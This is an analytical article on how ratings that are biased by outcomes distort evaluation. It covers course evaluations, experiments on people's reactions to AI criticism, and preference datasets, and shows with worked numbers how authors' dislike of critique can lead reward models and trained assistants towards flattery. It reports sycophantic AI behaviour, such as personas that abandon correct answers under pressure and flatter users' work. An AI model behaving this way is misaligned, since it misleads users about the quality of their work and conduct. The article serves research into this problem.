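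Reweighting can only use grades that appear in every class. Wang and colleagues looked at 31 statistics courses taught in one semester at Indiana University and found that A was the only grade awarded in all of them. A reweighted average would have had to discard the ratings from all students with other grades.

They do prove that, without noise, the ordering method with a weight of zero finds the true qualities even from pass/fail grades, if the classes are large enough and each contains a fair share of both grades. The proof doesn't cover the example because it assumes that biases follow a bell curve, so that some students who fail have almost the same bias as some who pass. These borderline students make it possible to compare the teachers. The example has none, because a gap of two points separates the groups.

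### Choosing the weight

In practice nobody knows how much of the variation in ratings is bias and how much is noise. Wang and colleagues choose the weight by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to some of the ratings and testing how well it predicts the others. Ordinary cross-validation would split the ratings at random, but here each student in the test half needs someone with a similar grade in the other half. The procedure has five steps:

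1. Put all students in a single order that agrees with their grades, breaking ties at random.
2. Within each class, pair students who are next to each other in this order. Randomly put one of each pair in the training half and the other in the test half.
3. For each candidate weight, estimate the teachers' qualities and the students' biases from the training half.
4. Predict each test student's bias from the nearest training student in the order, or from the average of two who are equally near. Repeat this with many random ways of breaking ties and average the predictions.
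5. Add the predicted bias to the teacher's estimated quality, compare the total with the test student's actual rating, and keep the weight with the smallest average squared error.

If grades strongly affect ratings, a low weight should predict best, because the biases estimated from one half of the ratings also appear in the other. If grades have no effect, the estimated biases are noise and make the predictions worse, so a high weight should predict best. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the grades are distributed, the procedure recovers the true qualities in these two extreme cases as classes grow. They have no such proof for the usual situation, in which ratings contain both bias and noise.

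### Results with simulated ratings

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated ratings, for which they knew the true qualities. They tried 17 weights, including zero and infinity, and averaged the errors over 250 runs.

When bias was present and some classes had much better grades than others, the method was more accurate than the mean or median rating. The improvement was largest when there was no noise. When grades were spread evenly across classes, the method did about as well as the mean and median, since the bias affected every teacher alike. When there was no bias, it did worse than the mean because it adjusted for a bias that wasn't there.

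Cross-validation usually selected a sensible weight, most often zero when there was only bias and infinity when there was only noise. When both were present, it was noticeably less accurate than the best single weight, which can't be identified without knowing the true qualities. In a simulation with two grades and both bias and noise, it also did worse than the reweighted average.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used real grades from ten sections of a business statistics course at Indiana University, with about 50 students each. The ratings were still simulated, and the bias depended on the university's 13 grades, from A+ to F. The researchers gave the method either all 13 grades, the five letters without pluses and minuses, or only pass and fail. The method was more accurate with finer grades. With only pass and fail, its errors grew as the bias increased, although it still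 did better than reweighting when the bias was large.

None of these tests used real ratings, so they show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold. The Air Force and Naval Academy studies suggest a way to test the method on real data. A university could correct its ratings and check whether the corrected ratings predict students' performance in later courses better than the original ratings do.

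### What the method needs to know

The method requires that, in every class, students with lower grades have a bias at least as negative as students with higher grades. Wang and colleagues warn users to check this ordering separately before relying on it. It may fail for students with low self-esteem, who might accept a bad grade without marking the teacher down.

The method also treats any tendency of ratings to follow grades as bias. A student who fails because the teacher never explained the material has a good reason to give a low rating, but the method can attribute part of that rating to the grade. The same applies to an author who receives a low score from a reviewer who misread the paper. Correcting for outcome-induced bias can therefore remove justified complaints as well as the effects of wounded pride.

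The method can't remove a bias unrelated to the recorded outcome. If a whole class dislikes a demanding teacher regardless of grades, the model counts the dislike as low quality. Wang and colleagues cite the Bocconi study as evidence that ratings are poor predictors of later achievement, but their method might not have helped there, because the students rated their teachers before receiving any grades. To correct those ratings, a university would need to know what grades the students expected or how hard the course had made them work.

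Even when the right outcome is recorded, the correction depends on how finely that outcome is graded and whether different teachers' students overlap in the ranking. In the first example, A and B had students next to each other in the ranking, and each such pair limited how far apart the teachers could be. If all of B's students had ranked above all of A's, the ordering would have limited only how much better B could be than A, and A could have been better by any amount. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, this lack of overlap caused large errors when the ratings contained only noise, because low weights led the correction to estimate that the classes with worse grades had better teachers.

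In peer review, a conference should therefore keep each reviewer's scores as well as the final decision. The method may leave ratings uncorrected if they are grouped only by accept or reject, as with pass or fail, whereas scores from 1 to 10 provide many more comparisons. AI training data has the same problem if it records only whether a critique was harsh or mild. Wang and colleagues advise using the corrected ratings alongside ordinary averages, and looking for more information before deciding when the two differ.

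## AI feedback on people's own work and conduct: approval against results

Universities can compare student ratings with later grades because they record both. The developer of an AI assistant usually sees only the rating, and never learns whether the writer revised the work or whether the revision was better. Several research teams have recently given people AI feedback on emails, cover letters, reviews or personal conflicts, and recorded what people did next as well as how they felt about the feedback. But researchers need to measure approval and results for the same feedback to show that people mark down criticism that helps them, and not all of these teams have both.

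### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used written instructions to give one model, GPT-5.4-mini, three personas. They told the objective persona to judge claims on their merits, point out mistakes, and hold its position unless the user offered a new reason. The soft-sycophantic persona was told to agree first and raise any concerns gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona was told never to say that the user was wrong. A baseline version received no persona instructions.

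In one benchmark, a simulated user kept pressing the model to abandon its answer. The objective persona still gave the correct answer at the end 82% of the time, compared with 9% for the hard-sycophantic persona. All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the instructions had changed how the model dealt with people rather than its knowledge.

Another benchmark, closer to the case of the short story writer, compares a model's feedback on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics with and without the user's claim to have written it. Excluding ties, the baseline was more positive when the user claimed the work in 80% of comparisons, and the objective persona in 64%. If the claim made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

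Naveed and Fain then ran two studies with different participants. In the first, 200 people talked with a randomly assigned persona about three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. After each conversation, they rated on five-point scales how respectfully the persona had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted it and how satisfied they were.

In the second, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. They got at least two rounds of feedback from their persona and revised the emails themselves. Another AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which was which or which persona had given the feedback.

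| Persona | Correct answers after pressure (benchmark) | Satisfaction compared with objective (opinion study) | Rise in email score (writing study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 60% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 45% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 9% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People in the opinion study also rated the objective persona 0.7 to 0.8 points less respectful than the other three, and 0.5 points less trustworthy than the baseline. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap.

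However, the three columns of the table come from three separate tasks. The people who gave the objective persona low marks had been arguing about plastics and the working week, questions with no correct answer, and nobody had criticised their work. Naveed and Fain report no approval ratings from the writing study, so we don't know whether people disliked the objective persona's feedback on their emails. The gap therefore doesn't show that people mark down feedback that improves their work.

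The finding that email quality did not differ is also uncertain. After adjustment for the first draft, the objective group's final scores were 0.03 points higher than the baseline group's (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). The average email improved by only 0.30 points, so objective feedback could have increased the usual improvement by more than half without the study detecting it.

Nearly two thirds of the writers described their English as advanced, and a complaint about headphones may have left them little to improve. Nobody revised without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from writers rereading their drafts. Using scores of revised work as a training signal would require a harder task.

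The low approval ratings have more than one possible cause, because the personas differed in several ways. Naveed and Fain also told the objective persona to be brief, skip unnecessary praise and admit uncertainty, while they told the sycophantic ones to be warm and play down their doubts. Users may have disliked being contradicted, or they may have disliked a curt assistant that kept saying it wasn't sure. Respect ratings dropped the most, which might point to tone, but people may also feel disrespected when their views are contradicted. Naveed and Fain accept that they can't separate these explanations.

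Extra flattery didn't raise approval in this study. Participants rated the baseline assistant about as highly as the two sycophantic personas, perhaps because it was already quite agreeable. They approved less of an assistant that was more candid than usual.

### A harsh review with a positive summary

The cover-letter experiment by Yang and colleagues is more informative about criticism of people's own work, because the same 137 people revised their letters with the feedback and then rated it. The table compares those who received only the harsh critique with those who also received the positive summary of about 50 words. The last row averages over the high and low scores that Yang and colleagues assigned at random.

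| Measure | Harsh critique only | With positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| How positive the feedback felt (1 to 7) | 3.92 | 4.74 |
| Fairness of the feedback (1 to 7) | 5.45 | 6.17 |
| Fairness of the reviewer (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.80 |
| Writer's view of own effort and revision (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.62 |
| Blind raters' view of the revision (4 to 20) | 13.1 | 13.3 |

The summary raised perceived fairness but had no detectable effect on perceived usefulness. The names of these two scales are misleading. The fairness scale covered whether the feedback was fair, constructive and relevant, but also whether it gave helpful suggestions for improving the work. The usefulness scale covered whether the writers had applied the feedback and whether it had influenced their revision. So the summary made the writers call the same criticism more helpful, but they didn't report using it more.

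The results for their revisions were similar. Writers with the summary changed their letters about as much as the others did, but had a higher opinion of the result. Two outside raters, who did not know the purpose of the study, scored the revised letters for grammar, basic information, skills and qualifications, and found no significant difference between the groups. A developer who asked the writers to judge their own revisions would have credited the summary with an improvement that the outside raters didn't see.

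However, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The scores varied so widely that an experiment of this size would detect a true one-point difference only about half the time. The raters also scored only the final letters, so differences in how well people wrote to begin with added noise.

The cover-letter experiment assigned scores at random, which allows a test that the NeurIPS study could not provide, because NeurIPS reviews with different verdicts also differed in their comments. A score of 2 out of 5 made the feedback feel more negative than a score of 4 did (3.81 against 4.93). But Yang and colleagues report an effect on perceived fairness only for the summary.

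This suggests that a bad score alone may do less to make a critique seem unfair than the 1.41-point gap at NeurIPS implies. But the evidence is weak, because the job was fictitious and everyone received harsh comments, so even people who scored 4 had reason to resent the feedback.

People with low scores rewrote more of their letters than people with high scores did. Similarity between first drafts and revised letters averaged 0.81 and 0.87 respectively, where 1 means the same wording. The extra rewriting didn't produce clearly better letters.

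### When reviewers receive the criticism

Peer reviews can also be criticised. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system they built for ICLR 2025. It read each selected review alongside the paper and sent the reviewer suggestions about an hour after the review arrived. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the suggestions, and reviewers were free to ignore them.

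One reviewer, for example, asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then changed the question to ask about Llama 3 and a particular dataset.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% excludes 3,521 selected reviews that got no feedback, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even if none of these had been revised, reviewers would have revised 22% of the whole selected group, so the feedback clearly caused many revisions.

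To find out whether the revisions were improvements, the team asked two AI researchers to compare the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, these 100 came from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, and only a minority of reviewers took that much of the advice. The two researchers also didn't look at revisions from the control group, which might have been improvements too.

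Length may also have influenced the judges, since reviews revised after feedback grew by 80 words on average. However, the padding that raised ratings at NeurIPS was about six times as long, and many of the additions to the revised reviews had substance, like the more precise question about Llama 3.

The trial also measured later outcomes that don't depend on these judges. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the system had been assigned to comment on a review, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, though a long reply may also mean that the author had more to dispute. Acceptance rates didn't differ significantly.

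*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers, and interviewed nine of them, about what they thought of the suggestions, which the trial had not measured. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the reviewers rated the feedback 4.24 for usefulness and 3.88 for constructiveness, neither clearly different from neutral. They rated its relevance slightly higher, at 4.51. Yet 57% said they had revised their review. One interviewee didn't find the tool very useful but had expanded his comments from about 200 words to 250 because of it.

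Some reactions sound like ego threat. One reviewer complained, "I don't like this AI. It's like a critic", and suspected that senior reviewers would ask why an expert needed such advice. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (correlation of −0.30), although their reviews may also have needed less work.

Reviewers also had good reasons to be unimpressed. Several interviewees called the suggestions generic, and Thakkar and colleagues' own account supports them. Most of the feedback asked reviewers to be more specific. The system rarely pointed out a misunderstanding, because it first had to be certain and quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Chen and colleagues found that reviewers wanted help with the difficult parts of reviewing, such as placing a paper among earlier work. A neutral rating may be fair for a tool that improved the wording of a review but contributed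 little to its judgement.

The survey and the trial also can't be matched person by person. The surveyed reviewers were more than twice as likely to revise as those in the trial, so they were probably unusually keen. Nobody checked whether the people who rated the feedback poorly had written better reviews by following it.

### Being told you were wrong

People also ask AI systems about their own behaviour, and criticism of that can hurt more than criticism of an email. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people on personal conflicts. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of them in more detail.

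Whether someone should apologise to a flatmate has no factual answer, so the researchers used the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" as their standard. People there describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users vote on the answers, and the researchers treated the top comment as the community's verdict. They chose four posts in which the community had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had sided with the writer.

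In the first experiment, 804 people imagined that they had written one of these posts. Half read GPT-4o's affirming answer, and the others read an answer that told them they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had written this second answer in its own style, using the arguments from the human comment. Participants then rated the quality of the answer they had read and said what they intended to do, so the experiment measured approval and results for the same feedback.

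People rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality. Those who received them also felt about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 1.3 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the quality ratings in the published version were 9 to 15% higher across the three experiments. It also reports that 75% of people who received critical answers apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who received affirming ones.

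These results are worrying only if the community verdict is right, since a person who has done nothing wrong needn't apologise. Forum readers are close to neutral raters because they had no stake in the dispute, and they blamed the writer even though they heard only the writer's side. But their verdicts reflect the norms of the people who use the forum. The researchers also picked posts on which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed, and these may be less clear-cut than most.

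In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People again rated the affirming version about 9% higher in quality, and it again made them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends.

No community judged the real conflicts in the third experiment, however, so it has no standard for who was at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and they were right to give poor marks to an assistant that insisted they hadn't. The first experiment has such a standard but concerns an imagined person's conduct. A follow-up could show outsiders participants' accounts of their own conflicts and compare ratings only among the participants whom the outsiders blamed.

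Cheng and colleagues compared affirming answers with critical ones but had no truly neutral answer, so the 9% difference could come from praise raising ratings, criticism lowering them, or both. It would be useful to know whether criticism accounts for most of it, as bad scores did in the eyes-test experiment.

The difference was also fairly small. In the live chats it was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, about a third of the gap between NeurIPS authors' ratings of favourable and unfavourable reviews. The researchers had asked for low-stakes conflicts, and a rejected paper may matter more to its author than an old quarrel about a party invitation.

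### Softening the tone

Of the four teams, only Cheng and colleagues changed the tone while trying to keep the content the same. In their first experiment, they wrote each answer in both a neutral, machine-like style and a warm, casual style like a message from a close friend. The style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, so criticism was about as effective in a friendly voice as in a neutral one.

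The tone did affect what people thought of the assistant. The preprint reports effects on moral trust, a rating of qualities such as truthfulness and goodwill, and on people's willingness to use the assistant again. If the neutral style is the baseline in its regressions, as the wording suggests, the size of these effects can be worked out:

| Lead of affirming over critical answers | Neutral style | Warm style |
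|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| Willingness to return (1 to 7) | 0.83 | 0.26 |

On these estimates, a warm tone removed all of the disadvantage of critical answers in moral trust and about two thirds of their disadvantage in willingness to return. Both effects only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested several outcomes, so the exact figures are unreliable. The preprint reports no such effect on the quality ratings, which are probably the closest of these measures to a thumbs-up.

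Tone is therefore a plausible cause of low ratings, separate from any objection to what the critic said. The cover-letter experiment supports this. One participant who received only the harsh critique wrote, "I completely ignored the rudest parts." But the positive summary changed more than the tone. In Yang and colleagues' printed example, the critique calls a letter excessively informal and lists the writer's missing experience, while the summary calls the same letter a promising foundation and turns the complaints into suggestions. Writers may have rated this feedback fairer because it included praise and advice that the critique lacked.

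Polite wording doesn't always prevent resentment. The ICLR system typically told reviewers that "it would be helpful" to add a detail, and its designers had tested its feedback to make sure it was constructive. One reviewer, who compared the system to a critic, still objected to being corrected at all after he had finished his draft.

Telling a model to be gentler may also make it less accurate. Naveed and Fain's soft-sycophantic persona was allowed to disagree if it did so gently, but it kept the correct answer under pressure only 45% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline. Its instructions also told it to move towards the user's position when the user objected, so the gentle tone may not have caused the drop. Developers can reduce the risk by having the model decide on its criticisms first and then reword them gently, with a check that every point is still there.

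## Three preference datasets, and how a bias against critique reaches a reward model

Developers rarely train a reward model on critiques alone. They use large collections of choices between chatbot responses, where a request for comments on a short story may appear alongside a question about tax. If people mark down criticism of themselves, the responses they choose will probably side with the user too often, especially when they are the user.

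In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia make a similar conjecture, that reward models will become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a message also judges the responses to it. Their reason is that someone who holds a false belief will think a response repeating it is correct, not that disagreement wounds the person's pride. They didn't test the conjecture, but three public datasets allow a rough check because their creators used different kinds of raters.

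| Dataset | Who chooses | Whose message the responses answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | Their own |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | One they treat as their own |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | Some set in advance, some their own |

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors to Chatbot Arena type any message and see answers from two unnamed models. They vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad" before learning the models' names. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, in which 3,603 annotators each chose among four responses at a time.

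### Grading agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much the chosen responses in these datasets side with the user. Siding with the user isn't always flattery, because the user may be right, so the researchers had a language model grade each exchange in two steps.

The grader first picks out the claims in the user's message and gives each one of seven validity labels. A claim may be valid, for example, or invalid (the evidence refutes it), contested (experts disagree) or unverifiable (a personal experience that nobody else can check). The grader then scores the response for agreeability:

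- 0: strong challenge
- 1: soft challenge
- 2: clarifying questions
- 3: neutral
- 4: omission of a relevant concern
- 5: implicit validation
- 6: explicit validation

Suppose the short story writer says the plot has no holes. The claim is invalid, since no character could have sent the letter. A reply that praises the plot as watertight would score 6, and one that points out the problem with the letter would score 0 or 1. The grader would also flag the praise as inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

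Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses by hand, and the grader's flag matched their majority view 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that the majority considered acceptable, so the measured rate of inappropriate agreement is probably too high. The comparisons of agreeability are less dependable. The team repeated the analysis with two other models as graders. Any two of the three graders gave the same answer about which response was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, in only 54–61% of pairs.

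### A small preference for agreement

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. Their main measure is the agreeability margin, which is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The table's last column excludes comparisons in which the two responses were equally agreeable.

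| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 52% |

HH-RLHF had a larger margin than Arena only because it had fewer ties. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, Arena had the larger margin, at 10.2 points compared with 7.1 for HH-RLHF. Community Alignment had the smallest margin with all three graders.

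Part of the preference for agreement is reasonable, because people also dislike being contradicted when they are right. In Arena, inappropriate agreement appeared in only the chosen response more often than in only the rejected one, by 2.0 points. Wrongly challenging the user showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 4.1 points. In HH-RLHF, the two gaps were 2.3 and 2.5 points. A model trained to disagree more often, without becoming more accurate, would therefore lose some approval for good reason.

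### Claims about the user's own work and morals

The researchers also sorted claims by topic. The topic closest to critique is the user's own actions and outputs, which covers plans, decisions, and creative or intellectual work. The table gives the agreeability margins for this topic and for moral claims, which include the user's account of a dispute with someone else.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
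|---|---|---|---|
| User's actions and outputs, valid | 15.1 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| User's actions and outputs, unverifiable | 8.6 | 7.9 | −1.5 |
| Moral, contested | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Moral, invalid | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

If ego threat caused the preference for agreement, Arena voters should show it more strongly than crowdworkers who are only playing a user. They didn't show a stronger preference on claims about the user's own actions and work. People may find agreement pleasant to read, or playing the user may be enough to make criticism sting. This result fits experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated affirming answers about 9% higher whether they imagined a conflict or discussed one of their own.

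For invalid moral claims, the three datasets fall in the order that ego threat predicts. Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable response, crowdworkers favoured it slightly, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. But the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, so this one may have little more than 100, and at that size chance could move a margin by about 13 points in either direction.

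The grader also judged how open each user seemed to correction. On unverifiable claims, Arena's margin was 17.2 points when the user sounded defensive and 5.3 when the user invited criticism. In HH-RLHF, the margins were 5.6 and 8.4. This makes sense if defensiveness affects choices only when the defensive person makes the choice. Arena users who invited criticism and made invalid claims slightly preferred to be challenged, with a margin of −3.5. But the datasets barely differed on contested claims from defensive users, where the margin was 18.8 in Arena and 19.5 in HH-RLHF.

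From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Perhaps real users hold on more tightly to beliefs that matter in their lives, while crowdworkers find it easier to be sensible about problems that aren't their own. The two groups also wrote about different problems, which could instead explain the opposite trends.

### Not quite authors and outsiders

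Arena's voters count as authors because the responses concern their own claims. Community Alignment seems closest to a panel of outsiders, although its annotators also wrote some of the opening messages and every later message in a conversation. If authors do favour agreement, the difference between the datasets would therefore be smaller than the real difference between authors and outsiders.

The datasets also differ in how their responses were produced. Arena usually pairs answers from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also come from the better model. For the first turn in Community Alignment, a single model wrote three of the four responses together and was instructed to make them represent diverse values. Such responses can express different values but side with the user to a similar degree, which may be why 70% of the comparisons were ties.

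Two thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are in languages other than English, but this doesn't explain its small margin, because the margin in the English part is even smaller, at 0.7 points. The mix of claims may explain some of it, since Community Alignment contains more moral claims and more claims about the user's character than the other two datasets. Arena has more users who sound defensive than either of the others.

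A better test would ask outsiders to judge the same pairs of responses as the users. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale in *Chatbot Arena* to check vote quality. Graduate students re-judged a random sample of Arena comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the users 73–83% of the time and with one another 79–90%.

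Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The users chose the weaker of the two models more often than the graduate students did, but the analysis doesn't show whether the answers they wrongly preferred were also more flattering. Probably few of the comparisons involved criticism of the user's work.

### An earlier analysis of HH-RLHF

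Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices with the others held constant.

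Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response crowdworkers chose. However, no feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably cause some of the sycophancy in AI assistants.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this explanation is too simple, because the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is right. The two studies differ more in interpretation than in the size of the effect. A six-point effect would raise a 50% chance to 56%, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues report 59% for the same dataset, excluding ties.

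Each study controls for something the other doesn't. The regression compares responses that GPT-4 judged equally truthful, so it suggests that crowdworkers rewarded agreement for its own sake. But if GPT-4 missed some differences in truthfulness, the regression may have attributed their effect to agreement. The newer study accounts for whether the user was right, but doesn't hold qualities such as warmth or clarity constant.

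A reward model may learn to reward agreement even when the agreement in its training data is deserved. If users are usually right, rewarding agreement produces almost the same scores on that data as rewarding accuracy, and agreement is the simpler rule to learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They graded existing choices and didn't train a reward model on them, so their margins can't measure how much flattery a model would learn from the datasets.

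Sharma and colleagues also found that people can choose flattery even when their own pride isn't at stake. They wrote messages stating 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that persuasively agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

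The team also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. It scored the flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering reply, and even for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower only 45% of the time. Training may therefore discourage critiques less when they give reasons.

### When authors' labels outweigh the rest

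A bias among some raters can reverse what a reward model learns. Suppose an honest critique is better than a flattering reply by 0.5 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Neutral raters then prefer the critique 62% of the time. Raters who wrote the work being critiqued subtract 1.5 points from the critique because it hurts. This puts it 1.0 point behind the flattering reply, so they prefer it only 27% of the time.

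If authors supply a share s of the labels, the overall probability that a label favours the critique is:

P = 0.622(1 − s) + 0.269s

The labels don't show who gave them, so training has to fit a single score difference d to all of them. The average loss is:

−P ln σ(d) − (1 − P) ln(1 − σ(d))

Here σ is the logistic function. The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals P, which gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)).

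| Labels from authors | Labels favouring the critique | Critique's lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | +0.50 |
| 20% | 55% | +0.21 |
| 35% | 50% | −0.01 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.22 |
| 80% | 34% | −0.67 |
| 100% | 27% | −1.00 |

Once authors supply more than about 35% of the labels, the reward model scores the flattering reply higher, even if most raters are neutral and prefer the critique.

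The threshold depends on how much better the critique is and how many points authors subtract from it. If the critique were better by 1.0 point instead of 0.5, authors would have to supply 65% of the labels to reverse the order. With the 0.5-point advantage, authors who subtracted less than 0.5 points could never reverse it, because they would still prefer the critique themselves. If authors supplied less than 20% of the labels, they couldn't reverse it however strongly they disliked criticism.

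A penalty of 1.5 points is realistic for criticism that matters a lot to its recipient. When NeurIPS authors compared two reviews that outsiders had rated about equally, they put the favourable one ahead 82% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 1.5 points. Ordinary chats seem to produce a weaker bias. The authors in the example choose flattery 73% of the time, while Arena voters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time when the two differed. For invalid moral claims, the Arena figure would be about 74% if ties were as common as in the rest of Arena.

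The relevant share is the proportion of critique labels that come from the person whose work is being critiqued. A company might get only a tenth of all its labels from users, but almost all of its labels on critiques of short stories from the people who wrote the stories. If it relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, authors supply every label on critiques of their own work.

A reward model can also learn to favour flattery only when users say they wrote the text, because its input includes the user's message. If "I wrote this" appears mainly in examples labelled by the text's own author, the model can learn to reward praise after those words and honesty elsewhere. This may partly explain why Naveed and Fain found that assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it.

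### Why more labels don't help

If the mixture of raters stays the same, collecting more labels won't remove the bias and will make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking. Suppose authors supply half the labels in the example, so that 45% of labels favour the critique in the long run. With 100 labels, there is about a 12% chance that a majority will favour the critique by luck. With 1,000 labels, the chance is about one in 4,000.

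Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same arithmetic for paid annotators under stress. If stress affects a fraction f of labels and changes the probability of a choice by δ, the overall probability changes by fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward model scores one response 0.12 higher than the other.

They add that annotators who share an employer and working conditions may make similar errors. In their example, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which makes their labels only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure and the size of the workforce falsely reassuring.

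All these numbers are invented, and the hypothesis is still untested. Its main prediction is that the longer annotators are exposed to distressing material, the more they will favour unconditional validation. Only AI developers and their contractors have the records needed to test this. If the prediction is right, the paid outsiders in the example would not be neutral either, and authors would need to supply fewer than 35% of the labels to reverse the order.

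### How training enlarges the bias

A reward model that gives flattery slightly higher scores can produce an assistant that flatters most of the time. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. A low β keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour.

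Suppose an untrained assistant writes the critique half the time and the flattering reply the other half. The table shows how often it would flatter after training on two of the mixtures from the example.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Authors supply 20% of labels | Authors supply 50% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 5 | 26% | 75% |
| 10 | 11% | 90% |

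When authors supply half the labels, raters choose the flattering reply only 55% of the time, but strong optimisation makes the assistant flatter 90% of the time. Reducing the authors' share to a fifth means the same optimisation nearly eliminates flattery. A modest change in who labels the data can therefore greatly change how often the finished assistant flatters.

Real assistants can write many different critiques and many kinds of praise. For this general case, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that the share of flattering responses changes by:

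Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

A is 1 for a flattering response and 0 for any other, and the covariance and average are taken over the untrained assistant's responses. Flattery increases if it is over-represented among the responses with the highest scores. Optimisation adds little flattery to an assistant that almost never flatters. If 1% of its responses were flattering at the start, the strongest optimisation in the table would raise that share only to about 8%.

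When optimisation is weak, training shifts the assistant towards whichever type of response, flattery or critique, has the higher average score. When it is strong, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every critique scores 0, while nine in ten flattering replies score −0.5 and the tenth scores 2. Flattery has the lower average, and training with β at 0.5 reduces its share of responses slightly, from 50% to 49%. With stronger optimisation, at β = 3, its share rises to 98%, because the assistant learns to produce the one kind of flattery that scores well. A developer who checks only average scores would not expect this increase.

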